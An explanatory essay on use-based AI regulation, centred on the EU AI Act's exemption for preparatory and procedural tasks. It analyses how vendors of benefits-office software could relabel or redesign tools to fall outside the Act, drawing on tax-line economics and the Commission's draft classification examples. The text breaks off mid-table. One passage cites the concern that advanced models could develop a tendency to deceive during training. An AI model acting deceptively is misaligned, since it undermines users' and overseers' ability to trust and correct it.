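# Defining regulated AI uses by function, and how the boundary can be gamed

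## What it means to regulate AI by what it is used for

Use-based regulation of artificial intelligence attaches legal duties to the purpose a system serves. Such a law may require testing, record-keeping and human oversight when software helps decide who receives a state benefit, but require nothing when the same software writes a staff newsletter. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and US states have passed or debated similar laws. The *scope* of such a law (the systems, uses or organisations it applies to) depends on how lawmakers define the functions it covers. Many of these laws exempt tools that do administrative, procedural or preparatory work inside an organisation. This *internal-efficiency exemption* creates a difficulty, because an exempt tool may write the summary on which an official bases a decision.

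The EU AI Act regulates acts of supply, but how heavy the duties are depends on what a system is used for. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three acts that bring a company under the Act: placing an AI system on the market, making one available and putting one into service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the "high-risk" class, to which most of the duties apply. One route covers safety components of products that EU product law already regulates. The other covers systems whose use appears in Annex III, a list at the back of the Act. Decisions on public benefits are on that list because, as the Act's preamble explains, claimants typically depend on the benefit and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority that grants it. Duties for the listed uses start on 2 December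 2027, after lawmakers postponed them in 2026.

"Use" here means only the *intended purpose*, which is the purpose the *provider* (the organisation that supplies the system) states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) puts it to a different purpose that is high-risk, the deployer takes on the provider's duties.

### Why rules follow uses, and why they spare office work

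Until recently, most AI systems did one job, such as ranking job applicants or scoring loan requests. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems made a coherent target for law because they shared a function, which was to help people make decisions. They therefore raised the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, and one set of rules could address those concerns in any sector. But companies can use a single general-purpose model such as GPT-4 to screen tenants, write children's stories, draft legal documents or produce code, and each use carries different risks. The only features these uses share are technical ones, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and these are poor guides to harm. Rules that target the model are therefore "broad in scope, but shallow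 in substance". Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should target use cases and impact instead.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, are also critical of technical thresholds. They cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. But they also distrust use-based rules for the most advanced models. A tendency to deceive, for instance, would form during training, and the people who later use the model can do little to detect or address it. This objection is strong for some risks and weak for others. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves set aside narrow systems that process insurance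 claims, and software in a benefits office is similar. EU lawmakers adopted both kinds of rule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

Lawmakers exempt internal work partly to limit compliance costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Even €40,000 would probably make a tool that sorts mail too expensive to be worthwhile.

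The number of harmless tools is a second reason. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects federal agencies' lists of their AI uses. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to require a separate report on every use of off-the-shelf commercial software, so agencies need only certify each year that such uses exist. Even so, the 2025 inventory listed 3,611 individual uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

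Ball and Ramakrishnan show what can happen when a law makes no allowance for this volume. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments and risk management plans wherever AI made decisions with a material impact on a person's access to services such as banking or to opportunities such as employment. It defined "decision" broadly enough to include the small choices that lead to the final one. A firm that advertised a job on social media would plausibly have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advert. An employer who used a language model to help write the job description might have needed one too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such laws could catch millions of benign uses. This is a hostile reading of the bill, and a court might have rejected it. The first example is also less absurd than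 it looks, because people can't get a job through an advert they aren't shown.

The third reason is the belief that a human decides. If an official weighs the evidence and signs the decision, the law already has someone to hold responsible, and the software seems incidental. *Recital 53* of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph with no operative force of its own, contains a more careful version of this idea. It says that a system lacks *material influence* when it has no impact on the substance of a decision, and so none on its outcome. The mere presence of a person does not establish this, because people tend to over-rely on AI advice and repeat its errors, as Yew and colleagues point out. Researchers call this habit *automation bias*.

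### Three ways to draw the line

Two of the three methods take their names from financial regulation. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) distinguishes rules that constrain one activity on its own from rules that constrain the combination of activities inside a firm. The paper classifies rules by what they constrain, but the same distinction works for what triggers them.

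*Activity-based scoping* applies a rule to anyone who performs a listed function, whatever the consequences in the particular case. For example, operational standards for payment services can apply to any firm that moves customers' money, whether it is a bank or a technology company.

*Entity-based scoping* applies a rule to a whole organisation because of the kind of organisation it is, so the rule covers all its internal uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch such a rule, which would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general models.

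*Effects-based scoping* applies a rule to anything that influences a protected outcome, whatever it is called. For example, the Colorado General Assembly's 2026 law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. According to the legislature's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, such decisions include those on public benefits, and the technology's output can be a score, a ranking or "other information" that guides or assists the person deciding. A summary of a claimant's file could therefore qualify.

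Each of the three methods has a weakness. Staff at the IMF (2014) drew the first two as a grid of firms and activities. If a rule covers only one type of firm, the activity can move to another type. An activity-based rule still applies after that move, but it fails when firms shift into a neighbouring activity that nobody listed. Financial regulators know this problem well from the edge of their *regulatory perimeter* (the line between what they supervise and what they do not). Effects-based scoping leaves no neighbouring activity to shift into, but its coverage is uncertain, because somebody has to show the influence, and an office cannot always tell in advance whether a summary will sway its staff. The AI Act combines methods by listing the functions that bring systems into scope, then exempting some of those systems if they do not materially influence decisions.

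### The chain from evidence to outcome

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury claims sickness benefit. There are six steps between the injury and the payment, and software can act at each one.

The office first collects evidence, such as a form, doctors' letters and interview notes. Staff may use a translation or speech-to-text tool at this stage, and a mistranslated symptom enters the file as a fact. Sorting then determines where each paper goes and which claims staff open first, and a misfiled letter is effectively lost. Next, someone summarises the file, turning perhaps sixty pages into one, and anything the summary omits won't affect the decision unless the caseworker opens the file. Someone then recommends an answer or a closer look, and the answer and its reasons are drafted before the caseworker decides.

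Drafting can come before or after the decision. If the caseworker sees the draft before deciding, they have a conclusion to accept or overturn. A later draft cannot change the decision, but it does contain the reasons that the claimant has to answer on appeal.

Activity-based rules apply most easily to recommending and deciding, because those steps look like decisions. An exempt tool acts earlier in the process, where it changes what the caseworker knows or how soon the claim gets attention. But the step alone does not determine how the law treats a tool. In its draft examples for benefits offices, the European Commission treats two kinds of sorting differently. A system that only names the official who should handle an application falls outside the listed use, but one that assesses and ranks applications for unemployment support is high-risk, because the ranking affects when and whether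 people get help.

### A benefits office with four tools

The office that handles this claim might use four tools. Tool A files incoming letters. Tool B summarises each claimant's file. Tool C drafts the decision letter after the caseworker has decided. Tool D scores claims for risk so that staff can check the suspicious ones more closely.

Tool A looks harmless. Recital 53, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists classifying incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task. If the tool misfiles a letter, the letter still exists, and a claimant who knows about it can ask where it went.

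Tool D looks regulated. The Commission's draft examples include a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes every flagged case to a human case handler. The Commission still classes this system as high-risk, because a flag exposes the claimant to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

Tool C is similar to A as long as caseworkers decide before they generate the letter. If they get into the habit of generating it before deciding, to see how it comes out, C becomes a recommender even though its code hasn't changed.

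Tool B is the hard case because it gives no score or recommendation, yet it produces a *relied-on document*, one that the decision-maker uses as a basis for the decision. The Commission's draft discusses a similar system, which summarises medical reports for a case handler who will grant or deny healthcare benefits. The draft places that system within the listed use but outside the high-risk class, because it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

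That second ground is most likely to fail where the tool is most useful. An office buys such a tool to save time, and a caseworker who reads the summary and then all sixty pages has saved none. The caseworker could instead check only the passages that the summary cites, but then the tool has chosen which passages count as relevant.

A summary can also do harm without containing an error. Suppose the worker's doctor wrote that she can stand for an hour on good days and cannot leave her bed on bad ones. If the summary includes only "can stand for an hour," she may lose the benefit, even though the doctor did write those words.

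### Mistake, gaming and evasion

An AI tool that sways outcomes may be exempt because someone made an honest mistake, lawfully gamed the boundary, or broke the law. These cases look much alike from the outside.

Mistakes are easy to make because the AI Act relies on *self-classification*, in which providers judge whether their own systems are high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. A provider may assume in good faith that a system is not high-risk if a person signs off on its output. Under the Commission's draft, sign-off is not enough, because human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. This is hard to reconcile with the summariser example, where human review is part of the reason the system is exempt. A classification can also become wrong when the use changes.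 For example, an office may buy a general assistant to tidy up notes, and caseworkers may then start asking it whether a claimant qualifies, without anyone reviewing the classification.

*Boundary gaming* means arranging or describing an activity so that it falls outside a definition while its effect stays much the same. Suppose the vendor of tool D removes the numerical score and has the software write a file summary that ends with "points to check", listed worst first. The brochure now describes a summariser, but caseworkers scrutinise the same claims as closely as before. Yew and colleagues call this *avoision*, between avoidance and evasion, and define it as conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and benefits the firm. They concede that little of this conduct has been documented under the AI Act so far, so their catalogue consists largely of predictions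 with precedents from other fields. One prediction relevant to benefits offices is that firms will add a human "veneer", a person whose presence lets the firm argue that the system has no real autonomy.

Evasion means breaking the rule outright, usually with some concealment. For example, the office keeps tool D's score, uses it to refuse claims, and tells the authority that the software only files letters.

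The line between gaming and evasion can move. A vendor might prohibit high-risk uses in its terms of service while its sales material shows benefits offices using the product for those purposes. The Commission's draft guidelines treat such a disclaimer as insufficient, which would make the product high-risk and the vendor's inaction a breach. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively, so for now the vendor can still argue that its disclaimer is enough.

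The three also need different remedies. Clearer examples help a provider who made an honest mistake, and inspections can expose an office that lies about its software. Neither does much about gaming, because a more precise list also shows vendors how to stay just outside it, and an inspector will find the paperwork in order. To address gaming, lawmakers have to change the rule, for instance by adding an *anti-circumvention rule* that brings an arrangement back into scope when its purpose was to avoid the law.

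## Why organisations move across a regulatory line

A vendor has a reason to look for the edge of a rule only when complying with it is a burden. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, examined the consequences during the financial crisis in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). He accepted that governments might first have to close the obvious gaps in the rules, but argued that almost any system of financial regulation would still have a problem at its boundary.

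If a regulator places a costly duty on one group of firms, and the duty makes them do something they would not otherwise do, those firms must earn less or charge more than competitors just outside the group. Customers then move to those competitors, and some regulated firms reorganise to fall outside the group too. The regulator ends up supervising a smaller share of the activity that prompted the duty.

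An outflow therefore does not prove that a rule is badly drafted, because any rule that imposes costs causes some outflow. Goodhart and Avinash Persaud had proposed varying banks' capital requirements with the state of the economy, and Goodhart counted this among the proposals with a boundary problem. He expected critics of any boundary to complain of unfair competition and more expensive borrowing, and thought they were right "up to a point".

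Besides the border between regulated and unregulated activities, *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) considers the border between countries, which is also porous because legal systems differ. Both borders matter for AI. A benefits office can replace a regulated scoring tool with an unregulated summariser, or the vendor can turn its scoring tool into a summariser. The vendor can also move its servers and staff abroad, although the office can't move.

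### How a line changes the products beside it

Tax law has the richest record of this behaviour, because tax authorities must sort a large number of products into categories with different rates. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) studies taxes that depend on a product's observable features, such as the number of wheels on a vehicle. The tax jumps when the feature crosses a threshold, and economists call this jump a *notch*.

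Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers responded with a three-wheeled motorcycle whose long benches seated up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon appeared on the market. American manufacturers avoided a tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or longer by making arrows of 17.9 inches.

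Products collect at the threshold because a small design change can secure the whole tax saving. The algebra here simplifies the published model, in which buyers have different tastes. Suppose the design that buyers like best lies a small distance *d* beyond the line. If the manufacturer pulls it back to the line, buyers lose roughly *kd*², where *k* measures how much they care about the feature. This loss is tiny when *d* is small, but the tax saving *T* is the same however short the move. The manufacturer therefore pulls the design back when *kd*² is less than *T*, that is, when *d* is less than √(*T*/*k*). Designs just beyond the line move back and cluster on the low-tax side, while designs far beyond it stay where they are and are taxed.

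The clustered products are worse than the ones they replace, since buyers would not choose them if the tax were the same on both sides of the line. Regulation can have the same effect, and Gillitzer and colleagues say their analysis extends to many regulatory provisions.

Lawmakers can change both terms in the formula, starting with *T*, the difference in treatment, which they can reduce. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation and tax-driven product innovation* (Kleven and Slemrod, 2009) concludes that the more alike two goods are, the smaller the optimal difference in their tax rates. *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) discusses sharp lines, where a small change in circumstances leads to a large change in treatment. On a sliding scale, duties would rise gradually. Lawmakers can also raise *k* by basing the line on a feature that buyers would hate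 to give up.

The two papers that Kleven and Slemrod co-wrote differ on whether lines should prevent all avoidance. In the 2009 paper, the best lines prevent avoidance products altogether. In the 2017 paper, some avoidance is worth tolerating because a system with no lines has drawbacks of its own, and the line should go, other things equal, where few people would cross it.

### Placing the line where leaving is hard

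The legal scholar David Weisbach observes in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* (1999) that transactions range continuously from a clear loan to a clear share in a company, so wherever the line falls, the transactions on either side are close substitutes. Courts and officials often respond by asking what a word such as "corporation" really means. Weisbach calls this approach "platonic" and thinks it fails, because the word's meaning is least clear in the cases that someone has to decide.

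His main example is the American test that once separated corporations, whose profits the government taxed twice, from partnerships, whose profits it taxed once. Officials counted four features, including centralised management and unlimited life, but lawyers found the features easy to fake. For example, a firm's life counted as limited if a member's death would dissolve it, even if the other members could simply agree to keep it going. In 1996 the Treasury dropped the four features, which left public trading of a firm's shares as the main dividing line. A firm can avoid that line only by giving up public investors.

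Weisbach illustrates the difference with ten similar businesses, each of which would owe $100 if it counted as a corporation. Under the public-trading line, six would count but one of them would escape, so the government would collect $500. Under the four features, all ten would count but four would escape, so it would collect $600. Those four escapes would cost $30, $60, $80 and $90, or $260 in total, compared with $80 for the one escape under the public-trading line. Using the four features would therefore raise an extra $100 in tax but lead firms to spend an extra $180 on avoidance.

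A line can also be too hard to avoid. If one business spends $99 to escape the public-trading line, while four spend $20 each to escape the older test, the older test wastes less money and raises more. This applies only partly to AI regulation. A government that loses revenue at one line can raise it with another tax, as Weisbach points out. But a claimant whose benefit an office wrongly refuses gets nothing back when another office complies with the law.

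Lawmakers also have to choose how precisely to write the line. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes a rule, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, from a standard, whose content a court or official settles afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards usually take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for those who judge them later. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, their conduct is more likely to match it.

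Rules that make it easy to tell which side of a line a product falls on also help those who want to stay just outside it. In 1969 Congress gave the Treasury authority to say which securities count as debt and which as equity, a question the courts had until then handled through hundreds of untidy decisions. The Treasury proposed detailed regulations in 1980. As Weisbach recounts, investment bankers soon devised a security that counted as debt under the regulations, although no court would have accepted it as debt before. The Treasury withdrew the regulations before they took effect. But bankers exploited the courts' looser approach too, selling a security that was debt for tax purposes and preferred stock for nearly every other purpose. It effectively replaced ordinary preferred stock.

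The EU AI Act uses both rules and standards. Its list of high-risk uses works much like a rule, so providers can read it and design around it. The test for leaving the list, "material influence", is a standard. It is harder to design around, but providers make the first assessment themselves and must guess how an authority will apply the test.

### A small model of leaving

The model below combines these ideas, using invented numbers for illustration. One hundred organisations each use a tool that a rule covers, and compliance costs each of them €50,000. An organisation can instead redesign its tool so that the rule no longer applies, and it does so whenever redesign costs less than compliance. Redesign costs are spread evenly across the organisations from zero to €100,000, so half of them redesign. If compliance cost €80,000, eighty would redesign, which illustrates Goodhart's point that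 more organisations avoid a rule when it costs them more to comply.

Suppose lawmakers move the line so that redesign costs organisations between €40,000 and €140,000. Only those with costs below €50,000 cross it, and they make up a tenth of the total.

The number of organisations that leave doesn't measure the effect on the people these tools are used on. Suppose 100 tools each cause ten wrongful refusals of benefit a year, and compliance cuts this to four per tool. Without the rule, there are 1,000 wrongful refusals a year. The number under the rule depends on whether the redesign changes only a tool's label or also removes the fault that caused the refusals.

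| Where the line lies | Organisations that leave | Wrongful refusals if redesign changes only the label | Wrongful refusals if redesign removes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign costs €0 to €100,000 | 50 | 700 | 200 |
| Redesign costs €40,000 to €140,000 | 10 | 460 | 360 |

The line that is harder to cross prevents 240 more wrongful refusals if redesign is cosmetic, but the easier line does better if redesign removes the fault, because every organisation that leaves has then repaired its tool. Lawmakers should therefore worry less about how many organisations leave than about what they have to change to leave.

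The harder line also raises total spending on compliance and redesign from €3.75 million to €4.95 million, an increase of €5,000 for each additional refusal prevented. But under the easier line, with cosmetic redesign, €1.25 million of the spending goes on changes that help no claimant.

Under a sliding scale, a redesigned tool would still carry light duties. If these cost €20,000, crossing the line would save an organisation only €30,000, and thirty organisations would cross the easier line instead of fifty. The drawback is that organisations whose tools were always on the light side would also have to pay the €20,000.

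The model's weakest assumption is that redesign costs are evenly spread. Software is easy to change, so most real costs may be close to zero, in which case far more than half would leave. A vendor also pays for a redesign once and can spread the cost over all its customers, whereas some compliance costs recur. On the other hand, the model leaves out buyers who want a regulated product because they trust it more.

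### Turning a recommendation into a summary

The vendor of a tool built on a language model can redesign it by doing little more than editing the model's instructions. If the tool ends its reports with the word "refuse", the vendor could instruct it to end with the facts that count against the claim instead, much as the vendor of tool D could replace a score with "points to check".

If a rule covers "recommendations" but not "summaries", many vendors will probably switch to summaries, because the change costs them almost nothing and buyers lose very little. This prediction is based on economic incentives and assumes that caseworkers respond to a pointed summary much as they would to a recommendation. If they read summaries more sceptically, the relabelling removes some of the harm as well as the duties.

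Weisbach's rule of thumb is to treat a thing like its closest substitute, allowing for the burden of making people change their behaviour. A lawmaker applying it to the benefits office would ask what the office would buy if it could no longer have the recommending tool. A summary that ends with reasons to doubt the claim would do nearly the same job, so it should be treated like the recommending tool. A chronological index of the documents is closer to the software that files letters and should be treated like that software. Vendors could call both products summaries, so a lawmaker could learn little from that label.

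Lawmakers could instead regulate any tool whose output reaches the caseworker before the decision. To leave scope, a vendor would then have to withhold the output from the caseworker until after the decision, which would remove most of the reason to buy the tool, so *k* is large in the algebra above. This line would also cover translation software and perhaps spelling checkers. Weisbach's warning about lines that are too hard to avoid applies to them, because a vendor of translation software would have no easy way to leave scope even if its product were harmless.

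### The moves Yew and colleagues expect

Yew and colleagues catalogue many forms of avoision besides relabelling. They sort them by whether the firm aims to escape the AI Act's scope, qualify for one of its exemptions, or fall into a category with lighter requirements.

The Act covers "machine-based" systems that operate with some autonomy, so a firm that adds a human veneer could argue that its system now runs partly on people or has no real independence. Yew and colleagues point to a similar American argument that a device maker can sometimes escape medical-device rules by placing a clinician at the output end. A firm might also add a *software veneer*, for example by having an AI model produce data that an ordinary rule-based program then uses to decide. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing" because the firm passes AI off as something simpler.

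Pointing to a nominal human reviewer seems a weak way to argue that a system falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of an AI system lists recommendations among its outputs, and a recommendation needs someone to receive it. It looks more promising as a way to claim the exemption for preparatory work, where the Commission's draft guidelines already count human review in favour of a tool that summarises.

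Firms could also exploit national borders. An AI system abroad might pass its output to a person abroad, who makes a decision that affects someone in the EU. The firm could then argue that only a human decision had crossed the border. The Act's drafters foresaw part of this, and its preamble extends the rules to foreign firms whose systems produce output intended for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues think this person's involvement still leaves room to dispute whether the AI produced that output.

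The catalogue covers exemptions for scientific research and open-source release. A firm might describe commercial work as research, or publish a model under an "open" licence while withholding what others need to use it. Japan similarly used a research exemption in the whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Neither exemption would help the vendor of a benefits tool much, because the open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems and the research exemption requires research to be the sole purpose.

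The catalogue has no case on the exemption for preparatory and procedural tasks, though Yew and colleagues cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's criticism that providers assess for themselves whether it applies. Given the economics above, this exemption deserves more attention than the ones they chose, because a firm can claim it by changing a product's description, while claiming the open-source exemption means giving something away.

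The Act's duties also depend on the type of AI, its level of risk and the firm's role. A company might sell a product to schools as a general-purpose model suited to education, because the Act's requirements are stricter for a high-risk education system than for a general model. A developer might train a small model on the outputs of a large one to keep the small model under the threshold of 10^25 computing operations, at which the Act presumes greater risk.

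The moves most relevant to a benefits office are those that affect who counts as the provider. A provider gains by describing its product's intended purpose narrowly, because a customer who goes beyond that purpose takes over the provider's duties. A customer also becomes a provider by making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. To avoid this, a customer might adapt the model with written instructions instead of retraining it, and claim to have changed nothing substantial even if the effect is the same.

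Yew and colleagues present these moves as hypotheses and support most of them with analogies from other fields. The analogies show that firms have looked for ways round costly regulatory lines, but not how often AI companies will do so. Several of the attempts also failed. American defendants who claimed a research exemption for commercial use of patented inventions lost in court. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not reach processing on its remote servers, but the judge refused to dismiss the case.

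In one of the few current examples, Workday, which sells recruitment software, has proposed AI policies that would apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. Yew and colleagues think this could let the company argue that software that only collates signals for a recruiter is not covered. If such wording became law, Workday would not need to redesign its software to avoid regulation.

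They propose a different remedy for each kind of move:

- For scope, lawmakers could state in an amendment or a technical standard that systems with human or software veneers remain covered.
- For exemptions, standards bodies could add criteria that tie each exemption to its purpose, such as what a firm must release before its model counts as open source.
- For categories, the EU could require independent third parties to carry out risk assessments, which would limit the freedom firms have to grade themselves.

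The clarifications about veneers and open source would move the line, and Goodhart's problem would reappear at the new line, though perhaps with fewer firms near it. Independent assessment changes what a firm must do to escape regulation. An assessor who tests whether caseworkers still follow the relabelled tool makes a cosmetic redesign expensive without adding much to the cost of a real one. However, the Act's preamble accepts that outside certifiers do not yet have enough experience, and limits their role for now. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that courts may reject some of these moves, that any written law may have loopholes, and that firms exploiting a loophole sometimes produce something useful.

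## The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory and procedural tasks

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act is the easiest exemption for a vendor of benefits software to claim, because it depends largely on how the vendor describes the product's task. It covers only systems that fall under Annex III, so a provider that relies on it accepts that its product does work listed there.

### How the list and the exemption fit together

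Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas, including employment, essential services, migration and the courts. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat this list as exhaustive. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a listed use, not merely because it operates in one of these areas. Article 6(3) exempts the system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions.

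A provider can claim the release if its system meets any one of four conditions. The system must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or spotting duplicates;
- improve the result of something a person has already finished, such as a drafted text that needs polishing;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
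- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The conditions differ in when the tool may act. A narrow procedural tool can run even while the caseworker is deciding. The second and third conditions require that a person has already finished, while a preparatory tool must finish its work before the assessment starts. A file summary that the software writes the night before the assessment is therefore early enough to count as preparatory, even if the caseworker reads it partway through.

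A system might nominally meet one of the conditions and still sway decisions. The Commission sees no need for a separate risk test for such systems, because it reads each condition in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. On this reading, a tool that shapes outcomes is not preparatory. The provider argues about what kind of task its tool performs and does not have to measure the tool's effect on decisions.

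A system that profiles people is not exempt, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data-protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. According to the Commission, sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because profiling involves a prediction, assessment or judgement. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks recruitment decisions for departures from company policy could meet the third condition, but it is not exempt because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

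The bar on profiling may prevent more boundary gaming than the conditions do. The vendor who replaced tool D's fraud score with a list of "points to check" still sells software that processes a claimant's data to judge how far to trust the claim, which looks like profiling. The vendor could reply that the software evaluates documents, not people, and two of the Commission's examples give this reply some support. Customs software that rates the risk of a consignment is not profiling, because it assesses goods. Border software that flags vehicles for unusually long journeys is outside the list, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. But a sickness claim is much harder to separate from the claimant than a lorry is from its driver, so the reply would probably fail for tool D.

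### Self-assessment and the cost of getting it wrong

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. If it does, neither the provider nor the deployer has to meet the high-risk duties. An office that uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people must tell them so, and they can ask what part the system played. The Act gives claimants neither right when the office uses an exempt summariser, although EU data-protection law has its own rule on automated decisions.

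Article 6(4) still requires the provider to document its assessment before the system goes on sale or into use, and to register the system in an EU database. The Commission expects the document to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why it falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can ask to see the document. A provider can complete it without any evidence of how caseworkers use the output.

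Authorities check exemptions afterwards. Under Article 80 of the Act, an authority that has sufficient reason to think an exempt system is high-risk must evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply within a set period. The provider then faces fines if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. For most breaches by providers, the Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

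An honest mistake therefore costs a provider little. Suppose compliance would cost a provider €50,000 a year, and an authority rejects its claim to the exemption after three years. The provider has saved €150,000 and owes no fine under Article 80 if it fixes the system in time. To fine the provider for the original classification, the authority has to prove the provider's motive. Internal emails might do that, as might a product history showing that the provider removed a score and then presented the same ranking as a summary. There would be no such evidence if the provider had designed the product as a summariser from the start.

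This leniency is defensible while the conditions are uncertain, since heavy fines for honest errors would push small providers to treat harmless tools as high-risk. But it weakens the deterrent in borderline cases, where a vendor can most easily claim that its error was honest. The deterrent may be weaker still when a public office builds its own summariser, because the office is then the provider, and each member state decides how far fines apply to its public bodies.

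### Where the exemption came from

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such exemption, so every system on the list would have been high-risk. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted a negotiating position that exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that a listed system be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider that saw no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which could object within three months. The final compromise has the four conditions and a duty to register, but it does not require the provider to notify an authority and wait.

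Sandra Wachter, an Oxford legal scholar whose criticism of self-assessment Yew and colleagues cite, argued in 2024 that the final Act relies too much on self-regulation and self-certification. She attributed this reliance and the Act's far-reaching exceptions to lobbying by technology companies and member states.

Her objection to self-assessment is strong because the provider has a financial interest in the answer. But it applies to most of Annex III, since providers of high-risk systems also mostly check their own compliance. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, outside assessment bodies currently have a role in only one Annex III area, biometrics. Prior approval would have subjected an exempt summariser to closer outside scrutiny than a tool that recommends refusing a benefit. The more specific problem with the exemption is that a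 provider that wrongly claims it has only had to write down why it applies, whereas a provider that wrongly certifies a high-risk system has at least had to test it, keep records and design it for human oversight.

### How the Commission's draft narrows the conditions

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date, as the newsletter datalawgy noted in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, and published a draft on 19 May. The compliance company Secure Privacy reported that the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of 2026. In early December 2026, the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still presented the text as a draft, so the examples below may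 change.

The guidelines are not binding, but Article 80 requires authorities to judge a disputed exemption by the Act's conditions "and the Commission guidelines". A provider that departs from an example in the guidelines will therefore probably have to explain why.

**Human involvement.** According to the Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, so human sign-off does not exempt a system. Human involvement can, however, affect whether the system meets one of the four conditions, because it can be evidence of how limited the system's task is. This is why human review helps to exempt the tool that summarises medical reports.

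The distinction is coherent but difficult to apply. Somebody has to require the case handler to review the medical reports, and the easiest way for a vendor to do so is to add a sentence to the instructions, which comes close to relying on sign-off alone. The better test is whether the handler could do the job without the tool's output. A handler who reads only the summary, and not the reports, would fail it.

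The Commission interprets the exemption's conditions narrowly because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. Sorting documents is procedural only if the software does not assess their value. A system that improves finished work may refine it but not propose a substantially different answer. To count as preparatory, output that informs a decision must be a "general input or factor", such as a list of relevant legal provisions, and not a recommendation or evaluation of the particular case.

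When several systems together materially influence a decision, the Commission assesses them as one. In one of its examples, an AI system calculates how often travellers on each route overstay their visas, and an ordinary rule-based program applies those rates to named travellers and flags some for further checks. Neither part is high-risk alone, since the first produces only statistics and the second is not AI, but the Commission classes the combination as high-risk. This closely resembles the "software veneer" that Yew and colleagues predicted.

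A provider therefore cannot exempt one part of an assistant that steers decisions, but the Commission will assess a truly separate tool on its own. If an office buys a summariser from one vendor and a scoring tool from another, the summariser is not exempt when it feeds the scoring tool, because its output helps shape the score. It can be exempt when it feeds only the caseworker, even though the caseworker may depend on the summary as much as the scoring tool does.

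The European Commission also rejects bare disclaimers for general-purpose products. If a vendor presents an assistant as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A vendor can still exclude them with a disclaimer that is clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials, and staff who ignore that disclaimer are misusing the product.

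### The worked examples side by side

The table lists a dozen of the Commission's examples. "Outside" means the tool does no listed work, so its provider has nothing to document or register. "Exempt" means the tool does listed work but meets one of the conditions.

| What the tool does | Setting | Draft classification | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files documents into fixed folders | Visas | Exempt | It does not rank, hide or filter anything |
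| Labels material "useful" or "less useful" | Any listed use | Not a narrow procedural task | It judges the value of evidence |
| Writes neutral summaries of interviews | Asylum | Exempt as preparatory | It suggests no outcome or next step |
| Highlights word-for-word differences between statements | Asylum | Exempt as procedural | It does not comment on whether they matter |
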